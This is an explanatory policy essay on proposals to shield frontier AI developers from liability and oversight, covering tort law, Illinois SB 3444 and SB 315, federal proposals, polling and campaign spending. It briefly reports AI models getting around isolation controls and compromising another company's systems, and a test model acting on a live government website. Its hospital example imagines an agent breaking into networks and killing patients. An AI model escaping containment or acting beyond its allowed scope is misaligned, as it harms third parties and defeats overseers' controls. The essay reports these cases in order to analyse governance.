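# Arguments for freeing frontier AI developers from liability and oversight, and the replies to them

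## What liability and oversight mean, and who wants developers free of them

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Bills often define them by the amount of computation used in training, commonly more than 10^26 operations. American law can constrain these companies through liability and oversight. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, and injured people enforce it by suing. Oversight is supervision by government or outside auditors before or during a model's use. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have placed safety duties on frontier developers, but the governor vetoed it. Companies, investors, officials and safety advocates have argued ever since over how much liability and oversight the developers should face.

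Most of the argument is about how far to free developers, since hardly anyone asks for complete freedom from lawsuits. People ask to raise the standard victims must meet, limit damages, or remove state law. Each of these would excuse different conduct, and understanding which conduct requires some knowledge of accident law.

### How a lawsuit over harm works

Most American lawsuits over accidental harm allege negligence, which is failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken. The injured person, the plaintiff, has to prove that duty, breach, causation and damage are each more likely than not.

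Suppose a developer releases a model without running a $1 million test of whether it helps users make biological weapons. A user gets that help, releases a pathogen and causes $5 billion in harm, and the victims sue the developer.

They must show that the developer owed them a duty of care. Courts usually find one where a company's own conduct creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury, but they hesitate more when a third person, here the user, does the direct damage. Then comes breach. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test for it in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge: a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. Suppose the missing test would have cut the chance of the attack by one in a thousand. Then P times L is $5 million, five times the price of the test, and skipping it was negligent.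 (Juries rarely see numbers like these, and for new technology nobody has a reliable P. The formula still describes the question they have to answer.)

The victims might fail to prove causation. They have to show that the attack would not have happened without the developer's carelessness, but it probably would have if the user could have found the same instructions in a library. They must also show that the harm was a foreseeable enough result of that carelessness for the law to hold the developer responsible. Damage means actual loss, so a near miss gives nobody a claim.

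Recklessness is conscious disregard of a serious and known risk, so the plaintiff has to prove that people at the company knew of the risk. If nobody there had thought about pathogens, the developer was negligent but not reckless. If an engineer had written a memo about the danger and the chief executive released the model anyway, a court might call that reckless. One drawback of this test is that it gives companies some reason to prefer that employees not put such warnings in writing.

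Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, so the developer in the example would owe the $5 billion even if it had run the test and the model had passed. American courts reserve this rule for a short list of activities, such as blasting with explosives. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says that the defendant's state of mind typically does not matter for highly dangerous activities. Whether training or releasing a frontier model belongs on that list is an open question.

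Product liability, the law that makes makers and sellers pay for harm from defective products, falls between strict liability and negligence. It focuses on the product rather than the maker's conduct. A plaintiff can point to a manufacturing flaw, a bad design or a missing warning. Liability for manufacturing flaws is strict. For design, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm at acceptable cost, which repeats much of the negligence inquiry. In the invented case, the victims would argue that a better safeguard against weapons questions was available and inexpensive. They would first have to persuade the court that a model is a product, since the doctrine developed around physical goods.

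### Acting after harm and acting before it

Liability applies only after somebody has been hurt. It can still change what companies do beforehand, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Oversight governs a company's conduct directly, for example by requiring it to publish information, run tests, let in an auditor or delay a release.

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out the considerations that favour liability or regulation. Liability works well where companies understand their own risks better than a regulator could, since it lets them choose their precautions. It is also cheap to run, because courts step in only when something has gone wrong. It works badly where victims could never trace the harm to its source, or where the company could not pay for the worst harm it might cause. A company that could not pay is judgment-proof. A loss of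 $500 billion costs it no more than a loss just large enough to bankrupt it, so the threat of the larger loss does not make it more careful.

Frontier AI developers know their models far better than any agency does, which favours liability, but the harms that most worry safety advocates are ones no company could pay for, which favours oversight. Shavell thought a mixture of the two often works better than either alone.

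Ordinarily, a company that has obeyed every safety regulation can still lose a negligence suit, because courts treat regulation as a minimum and ask whether a reasonable company would have done more. Lawmakers can change this by making compliance a full defense. Much of the recent dispute is about whether they should, and how much compliance to require in return.

The distinction between acting before harm and acting after it isn't exact either, because a court can issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, before harm occurs. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida has asked for something like an injunction, which would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

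### From complete immunity to ordinary liability

Immunity is a rule that defeats a lawsuit even when the defendant would otherwise have to pay. Almost no one openly defends complete immunity, which would end the victims' suit in the invented case regardless of the memo or anything else the developer had known or done.

A safe harbour is immunity that a company earns by meeting stated conditions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) describes one that would cover "critical harms", the bill's term for mass-casualty or billion-dollar damage. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published safety reports. Under that bill, the careless developer in the example would pay nothing, while the one whose chief executive ignored the memo could still be held liable. The bill therefore combines a safe harbour with a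 higher fault standard. A legislature could also raise the fault standard without attaching conditions, and require every plaintiff to prove recklessness.

A cap limits how much a developer has to pay without changing the test of fault. With a cap of $500 million, the developer would pay a tenth of the $5 billion and the victims would bear the rest. The cap would have no effect on harms below $500 million.

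Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, is harder to classify because its effect on liability depends on the statute's wording. In the United States, negligence and product liability law is mostly state law. A federal statute could override state AI regulations and expressly preserve private suits, leaving liability unchanged. But a broadly worded statute can bar suits too. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal law forbidding states to add their own "requirements" for certain medical devices also barred an injured patient's claims for damages. Someone who supports "one national standard" for AI may therefore want either uniform compliance rules or something close to immunity.

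Ordinary liability means that existing rules apply to AI as they do to anything else. Many safety advocates think this is too lenient and want strict liability.

### From no rules to a power to block release

People also differ on how much oversight they want, and their views on it need not match their views on liability. At one end of the range, developers face only the general law, with no AI-specific rules. The next step up is voluntary commitments. Lau and colleagues describe an accord that President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on September 29, 2026. In it, the companies voluntarily committed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

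Disclosure laws make some of this compulsory. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to write a safety framework and keep to it. The legislators behind RAISE originally included outside audits but dropped them after industry opposition, according to a passage from the newsletter Transformer reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 would require third parties to audit whether a company follows its own framework. The state's House passed the bill on May 27, 2026 (Berlinger and Correa, 2026, *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*). Two California laws of September 2026 set up state frameworks for certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

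In the strongest form of oversight, a government agency reviews a model before release and can refuse permission. One milder version, in a draft bill of Anthropic's that Politico published in October 2026, would require the government to first convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk.

Two Illinois bills also show that liability and oversight can change independently. SB 3444 would have reduced liability in exchange for published reports. SB 315 increases oversight without changing liability. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, amendments in May clarified that the bill creates no civil liability. At the start of the year, as SB 3261, it included a provision that made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

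### Who asks for less

Laboratories, venture investors, trade associations and public officials all appear on this side of the debate, and they want different things.

OpenAI testified for SB 3444 in the spring of 2026. Anthropic opposed it, and its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card", as Munis reported in April. By mid-May OpenAI had changed its position, and its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor". She said the company had backed the bill as a step towards common national standards and had not commented on the safe harbour, which some people had taken as endorsement. Her account is somewhat inconsistent with an earlier statement to WIRED, in which an OpenAI spokesperson praised the bill's approach for reducing serious risks while letting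 the technology reach people and businesses. Both companies eventually endorsed SB 315 and its audits.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants the federal government to make the rules for AI. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that the firm sent Congress a proposal with nine "policy pillars" soon after President Trump ordered his advisers to draft a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen gives a moral reason as well as a commercial one, calling the development and spread of AI an obligation to our children and to the future.

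TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, also favours a single national policy, but it objected to SB 315 on narrower grounds. Its representative Ninia Linero told a committee that the bill would have private auditors make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Someone who shares that objection can still think developers should be liable for the harm they cause.

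The Trump administration has been the most prominent advocate of light regulation among officials. David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, spoke of "getting a lot of red tape out of the way". Trump dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax" in September 2026 and promised not to hinder the industry's growth, but signed the accord with its auditors later that month. His party is divided. Republican leaders twice tried and failed to attach preemption to must-pass bills, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Yet Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, also a Republican, attacks AI as a threat to working people.

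### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides have paid for influence. The largest spender has been Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. These gifts came from individuals, and a company can support different policies from its president. OpenAI later supported audits in Illinois.

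In February 2026 the network planned to spend $125 million over the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The article mainly reports Anthropic's gift to Public First, a rival group that wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $1 million. Some of the company's money should not be counted as campaign spending. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that none of it go to elections.

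AI super PACs spent much less than planned. Two days after the November vote, Stan reported that they had spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, citing a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Late filings could still raise that figure. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a total of $250 million, which includes $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry. Neither total includes lobbying, which companies report separately.

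The AI money went mostly to primaries. Sledge counted $50.7 million spent on them, and found in late October that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The biggest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, lost. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, though Sledge's total for the race is somewhat lower, at $21.3 million. In South Carolina, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, who also lost.

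Both results support only limited conclusions. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, had also campaigned on AI safety. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, mocked her as "Data Center Darline", which suggests a local grievance about electricity and land more than a view on liability. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

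### What the polls asked

Polls show large majorities against freeing developers from liability or oversight, though the size of the majority owes something to whoever wrote the question.

The most lopsided poll result on immunity comes from the Secure AI Project, a safety group. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, told WIRED that the group had asked people in Illinois whether AI companies should be exempt from liability, and that 90 percent were opposed (reproduced in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill*, 2026). Wisor was paraphrasing the question, but if the actual wording was similar, respondents were rejecting complete immunity, which is more than SB 3444 offered.

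A survey for the advocacy group Demand Progress is more useful because the whole question is public. In the *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 59 percent chose the statement that people harmed by faulty AI recommendations should be able to hold developers or deployers liable. Twenty percent thought Congress should protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm, and 21 percent were unsure. The wording favored liability. The option for protecting companies gave the example of AI helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon, and few people would support a legal shield described that way. The option for lawsuits mentioned only "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations". Fairer wording would probably narrow the gap, though at about three to one, it could narrow a good deal without reversing.

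Opinion also depends on the harm. Toscano and Stone, writing for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, surveyed almost 6,200 people about "major financial fines or penalties" for AI companies in five situations. Seventy percent supported penalties when an AI gives instructions to a terrorist or talks a depressed teenager into suicide, 69 percent when a rogue system shuts down a power plant, 58 percent for a major error in a legal case, and 43 percent for wrong help with a student's homework. This is only indirect evidence about lawsuits, because a fine, unlike damages, goes to the state rather than the victim, but people seem to weigh the gravity of the harm much as a lawyer would.

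Two polls on preemption produced different but compatible results. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 75 percent preferred a single national policy to fifty state ones. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, only 16 percent would bar states from regulating AI. TechNet offered two choices and no "don't know", while the AI Policy Institute added a middle option, letting states act until Congress passes federal rules, which half its respondents chose. A voter can want one national law and also want state laws until there is one, and TechNet's question didn't specify whether the national policy would be strict or lenient. TechNet asked the question before and after presenting statements about China, startups and the burden of state laws, and support for a national policy rose only from 71 to 75 percent.

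In its survey summary, TechNet reports that 68 percent think states should not set "security standards" for AI. But the survey question was about "national security standards", and it is much easier to oppose states setting those.

Pollsters without a stake in the legislation also find strong support for oversight. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and that 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found that 65 percent thought government had done too little to regulate AI. The margin shrinks when the question names a drawback that people care about. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters whether the bigger risk was limited regulation or strict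 rules that might let a country like China take the lead; 43 percent chose limited regulation and 33 percent chose strict rules. These results don't establish whether the majority is right, and few respondents are likely to have thought about the difference between negligence and recklessness.

### Why a speaker's interest does not settle the argument

Nearly everyone in this debate has something to gain. Investors in AI companies would profit from lighter rules, Anthropic might profit from heavier ones if smaller rivals found them harder to afford, and safety groups raise money by warning of the danger. Rejecting arguments because the people making them stand to gain would therefore rule out nearly all the arguments on both sides.

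A speaker's interest matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word. When a company warns that a law would force it to delay its models, the company holds the evidence, so it is sensible to discount the warning until someone else has seen the figures. Interest also affects what people leave out, so readers can check an interested party's evidence by looking for missing information that would have hurt its case, as with the wording of the TechNet and Demand Progress polls. But where premises are open to inspection, their truth does not depend on who states them. Linero speaks for companies that would rather not be audited, yet her complaint that Illinois would have auditors work without national standards or certifications is partly correct. California created its certification framework only in September 2026, four months after she spoke, and it covers one state.

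## Immunity in exchange for published safety reports

Several proposals would protect developers from lawsuits over a disaster if they had published how they test their models and guard against disasters. Supporters argue that published safety plans reduce risk, that companies will publish more if the law protects them, and that a company that has met the conditions deserves no further penalty. If all three claims were true, the public would gain safety and lose only the ability to sue companies that had behaved well.

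Illinois's SB 3444 is the clearest example. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed it in February 2026. The bill is only a few pages long, so readers can easily compare what developers would have given with what they would have received.

### What SB 3444 would have excused

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would protect any person or organization that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta as the likely beneficiaries. The bill would not protect a hospital or bank that only uses one of their models.

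The immunity applies only to "critical harm", which means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or damage to property worth at least $1 billion. A frontier model must have caused or "materially enabled" the harm in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Many disasters fit neither description. If a model gave bad advice about drug doses and 200 patients died, the developer would probably still face ordinary liability, because doctors or nurses had acted on the advice.

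The bill gives no immunity to a developer that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Any other developer must have published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and must have published a transparency report at the time of release. The protocol is a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, danger thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and monitoring. It must also state "whether and how" outsiders will assess the risks, so a developer could meet this requirement by stating that no outsiders will assess them. The transparency report summarizes the test results and what the developer did about any risks it found. Developers may redact both documents to protect trade secrets, proprietary information or the security of the model. The bill sets no minimum level of safety and doesn't require an official to approve the documents.

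The protocol must explain how the developer will watch for critical harm after release, but the developer has to follow the protocol only before release. A developer that promised to monitor its model and then failed to do so would keep its immunity, unless its neglect was reckless.

Some developers could qualify without writing new documents. The bill waives both documents for a model if the developer doesn't reasonably foresee that it will differ materially from one it has already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol would also count as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the European Union's requirements under Article 56 of its AI Act, which provides for codes of practice for general-purpose models, or if it signed an agreement with a federal agency. That agreement would have to give the agency access to the developer's models for research and evaluation, and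 let the government release information about evaluations of public models. The agency would not have to conclude that the models were safe. Read literally, this clause treats the developer as having met every condition for immunity, including the one about recklessness, but a court would probably apply it only to the publishing conditions. A developer could also qualify by complying with another state's similar framework.

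The whole Act would stop applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. Developers would then lose the immunity unless Congress provided its own.

### A careless release and 120 deaths

Suppose a developer releases an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, for repairing computer networks. The developer has published its protocol and report, but it skipped a test, run by most of its competitors, that would have revealed that the agent sometimes breaks into other organizations' systems to finish a job. Nobody at the company suspects this. A customer leaves the agent running overnight with no one watching, and it breaks into a hospital group's network and shuts down equipment, killing 120 patients. A person who did this would have committed a crime, so the deaths are a critical harm under SB 3444.

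Suppose also that the courts put damages at $5 million per death, or $600 million in total, and that only the developer was at fault. Under ordinary negligence law, the families have to prove that skipping the test was unreasonable and that running it would have prevented the deaths. If they succeed, the developer pays the $600 million. Under SB 3444, the developer pays nothing because it was careless but not reckless, so the families and any insurers they have bear the loss. Under strict liability, the developer pays the $600 million, and the families don't have to prove carelessness.

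The table gives the developer's bill in this and some neighbouring cases, assuming that nobody suffered serious injury except the patients who died.

| What happened | Ordinary negligence | SB 3444 | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless release, 90 deaths | $450 million | $450 million | $450 million |
| Careless release, 120 deaths | $600 million | Nothing | $600 million |
| Reckless release, 120 deaths | $600 million | $600 million | $600 million |
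| Careful release, 120 deaths | Nothing | Nothing | $600 million |

Ninety deaths fall below the bill's threshold, so the ordinary rules apply and the careless developer owes $450 million. It would be better off financially if ten more patients had died. If an automatic cut-off had stopped the agent after an hour and kept the deaths to 90 instead of 120, the developer would owe $450 million more than without it.

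A company seems unlikely to leave out a cut-off for this reason, and if it knowingly did, it would probably be reckless and lose its immunity. The more realistic worry is that developers would spend less on ordinary safety work. If a $1 million test would reduce the chance of the 120-death accident by one percentage point, it prevents $6 million in expected damages. A developer that expects to pay those damages has a financial reason to run the test. SB 3444 would remove that reason for the largest accidents, though the developer would still care about its reputation, and its staff would presumably still want to prevent deaths.

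The threshold would also reverse the usual incentives in court, since the developer's lawyers would want to show that more people had been badly hurt and the families' lawyers that fewer had. The first family might sue before anyone knew whether the count would pass 100. A cap on damages would avoid the reversal, because the developer's bill would rise to the cap and stay there.

### Whether the trade buys any safety

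Writing a safety plan can help because the company has to decide what would be too dangerous before it has a finished product to sell, and employees and outsiders get a promise they can hold it to. No one knows how much this lowers the risk of catastrophe, because there is no record of catastrophes that would allow a comparison between developers with plans and those without.

SB 3444 would have weakened whatever benefit there is. A developer would keep its immunity by following its own protocol, and a less demanding protocol is easier to follow. Munis notes that the bill has no measure for enforcing the protocols. A developer that ignored its protocol could lose its immunity, but this would matter only after 100 people had died or been seriously hurt, or $1 billion of property had been destroyed.

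Disclosure laws can also miss the events they are meant to reveal. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organization GovAI, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI concludes that current rules don't reliably get incidents reported, investigated or used to improve safety. Incident reports differ from safety plans, but this evidence is a reason to doubt that publishing a document does much when nobody has to check it.

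The claim that companies will publish more if protected is weaker still. Anthropic and OpenAI both published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk in 2023 without being offered immunity, and California and New York have since required such frameworks. Because SB 3444 accepts compliance with another state's similar framework, a developer that already obeyed California's law could probably have gained immunity without publishing anything new. Lawmakers can also require publication without offering immunity in return, as Illinois's SB 315 does. It requires transparency reports and yearly outside audits, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

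A better argument for immunity is that it could make safety reports more candid. Plaintiffs can use a company's own documents against it, so a lawyer may advise the company to describe its tests vaguely and leave out its doubts. But SB 3444 gives the same immunity for a vague protocol as for a frank one, and it lets the developer make the initial decision about what to redact. To encourage candour, a law would have to reduce the protection for companies that concealed more.

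A company that did what the law required may reasonably feel that a further penalty changes the rules afterwards, especially since juries judge a decision after they have seen how it turned out. But damages in a negligence case mainly compensate the victims, and if the developer doesn't pay the $600 million, the families bear the loss. A developer that took reasonable care already has a defense to a negligence suit. The immunity would spare it the cost of a trial and the risk of a mistaken verdict, but it would most benefit developers that had been careless.

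How much protection a company deserves also depends on what it had to do to comply. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, federal approval of a medical device defeated a patient's suit. The Supreme Court noted that regulators spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application for that kind of approval. Those regulators could also refuse approval, whereas SB 3444 would not have required anyone to review a company's protocol.

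Two law professors who spoke to Munis thought the bill required far too little of developers. Anat Lior said that it set the bar very low, since proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard. A plaintiff could instead prove recklessness, but that would also require evidence from inside the company. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible", since developers would get almost complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for "a very weak requirement". Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability. His objection applies for anyone who thinks the threat of paying damages makes companies more careful, even if they want less liability than he does.

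### OpenAI's support and its retreat

OpenAI argued for the bill in April 2026 mostly by calling for uniform rules. PPC Land reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer, of the company's global affairs team, testified that federal regulation was needed to avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". She said state laws could help if they led towards harmonization with federal systems. That is a reason to want similar rules everywhere, but not a reason to excuse a careless developer from paying damages.

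Besides Anthropic, the bill's critics included Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, who called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". Even Cunningham wrote to Politico in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, and that Illinois would keep holding corporations responsible for negligence.

In May, Niedermeyer said that OpenAI had backed SB 3444 for the sake of common standards and not for its safe harbour. This fits what she reportedly said in April, but it does not fit the bill very well. The bill never requires a developer to publish a protocol or a report. Publishing only helps a developer qualify for the immunity, and without the immunity almost nothing in the bill would have any effect. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* also reports that the sponsor had described the bill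 as "an initiative of OpenAI".

Still, OpenAI's position had changed substantially. Transformer notes that its endorsement of SB 315 appears to be the first time the company has backed third-party audits in a state bill. The newsletter left open whether OpenAI had come to take the risks more seriously or had noticed that the politics were changing.

SB 3444 stalled in the Illinois Senate. The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times and then sent it back to the Assignments committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The official record lists no committee vote, and nothing further had happened by mid-June.

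### Trades that ask for more or excuse less

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would give developers immunity when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how the model performs and where it fails, and the specification for how the model should behave. It would also have to warn professionals about known weaknesses and update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure. A developer would lose the immunity if it engaged in recklessness, fraud or willful misconduct.

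Lummis's RISE Act differs from SB 3444 mainly in that a professional stands between the model and the victim. A doctor has a professional duty to check the model's advice and usually carries malpractice insurance, so an injured patient still has someone to sue. The RISE Act also has no threshold of deaths, so a developer would not gain from a larger accident. It would probably leave the developer in the hospital example fully exposed to liability, since no professional was using the network agent to advise a client. Its weak point is that it assumes professionals can catch the model's errors. A radiologist can look at a scan again, but may have no way of knowing that a model fails on one unusual group of patients if the developer has not found out either.

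Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government license private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers that chose to join. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims, meaning civil suits over injuries, when customers misused their models. They would lose this protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A private body could revoke a developer's certificate for breaking its standards, and the government could revoke the license of a body that ignored such breaches.

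Under Ball's plan, someone other than the developer would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough, and could do so before anyone was hurt. This makes it much more plausible that a compliant company deserves protection. But if developers choose their certifier and pay its fees, certifiers may compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball would rely on the government's power over certifiers' licenses to prevent this, which would work only if officials understood the technology well enough to recognize a lenient certifier.

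Ball's protection is also limited to misuse. In the hospital example, the customer gave the agent a legitimate job and the agent broke into the network by itself, so the protection would probably not apply and the developer would owe the full $600 million. If a customer had used a certified model to make a biological weapon, the developer would be protected unless it had been grossly negligent or worse.

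California's SB 813 began in 2025 with a similar design. State-approved private organizations would have certified models, and a developer could have used its certificate as a defense against claims for personal injury or property damage. The bill the governor signed in September 2026 no longer included this safe harbour, but it kept a state framework for certifying the organizations that evaluate AI. A developer can still show a jury a favourable evaluation as evidence that it took care, and the jury can decide how much weight to give it. It isn't yet clear how many developers will seek evaluations on those terms.

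### Protecting the report without excusing the conduct

A law can also protect a company for reporting a failure while leaving it liable for the failure itself. Aviation has done this for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport hit a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA pilots.

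In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses. NASA removes the names before passing on what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can fine pilots or suspend their licenses, may not use the reports to punish them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of an inadvertent violation some other way, it will generally waive the penalty for a pilot who reported the violation to NASA within ten days. The system does not prevent an injured passenger from suing the airline.

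A rule like this would help in the hospital example if the agent had broken into another network a month earlier and done no damage. The developer could report the break-in without being fined for what it disclosed, and an agency could warn other companies and their customers. If the developer then left the agent on the market and patients died, the families could still sue.

The difficult question is whether the families could use the report in court. It would be strong evidence that the developer knew about the danger, so the developer might hesitate to write it. One compromise is to keep the report itself out of court but let the families use the developer's underlying records, such as logs and test results. Neither the developer nor the families would then be worse off than if the report had never been written.

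In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website, after the practice form it was supposed to fill in failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government. The company had no promise of immunity, though one voluntary disclosure is not enough to tell how many incidents other companies kept quiet. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

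The White House responded by demanding that developers disclose incidents immediately (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety.

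In November the task force advised federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) summarizes this account from a newsletter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

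News outlets disagree about who would benefit. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes the advice as sparing AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. Newsroom America's summary refers instead to companies affected by AI-driven attacks. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), likewise concerns critical infrastructure providers, and EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) names the banking, energy and emergency services sectors. Most of this coverage suggests that the main beneficiaries would be the victims of attacks. In that case, the November advice was meant for different companies, so it did not withdraw October's warning to developers.

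Even on LeMagIT's reading, the advice is much narrower than SB 3444. It concerns what regulators do, and advice to federal agencies cannot by itself take away anyone's right to sue for damages. In the hospital example, the hospital group could report the break-in with less fear of a federal penalty for its own poor security, but the families' claim against the developer would be unchanged.

Congress has already protected one kind of reporting by statute. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share technical signs of a cyberattack with one another and with the government, and protects them from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing. It is due to expire on December 11, 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want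 Congress to extend it through 2035. The law lets a bank tell its competitors how hackers got in without being sued for sharing that information, but customers can still sue the bank for the security failure that let the hackers in.

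## The argument that users, not developers, are responsible

SB 3444 would have excused some developers from damages they would otherwise owe. Another argument, popular with investors and some AI researchers, is that developers usually shouldn't owe damages at all, because someone else did the harm. On this view, a model is a general tool, its developer can't foresee or control what other people do with it, and those who misuse it should be held responsible. Supporters of this argument want the law to regulate the uses of AI and leave the making of models mostly alone.

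If users, not developers, are responsible for misuse, that counts against oversight of developers as well as liability. A state that accepted the argument would prosecute a fraudster who used a chatbot, but it wouldn't make the chatbot's developer pay the victims or test the chatbot for safety before release.

### Who makes the argument

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has made this argument at the greatest length. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, its head of AI policy, Matt Perault (2025), compared a model to a hammer. If someone hurts another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and no legislature dictates how companies make hammers. He also pointed to the early internet. Congress put no duties on the protocols that carry web pages and email, but people who broke the law online were still liable. Perault thinks rules about training don't protect consumers directly, since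 they don't change whether a court can convict someone who commits fraud with AI.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, used the same reasoning against SB 1047 in 2024. In an essay for Time, he wrote that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. He concluded that "legislators should regulate applications rather than technology". In June of that year, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed and warned that companies would stop developing technology if they were liable for bad products that other people made with it.

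Google made a narrower claim in its comments to the White House in March 2025. It argued that a developer often "has little to no visibility or control" over how people use its model and so shouldn't be responsible for misuse, according to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025). Because this argument depends on the developer's lack of control, it doesn't excuse a developer that did have control.

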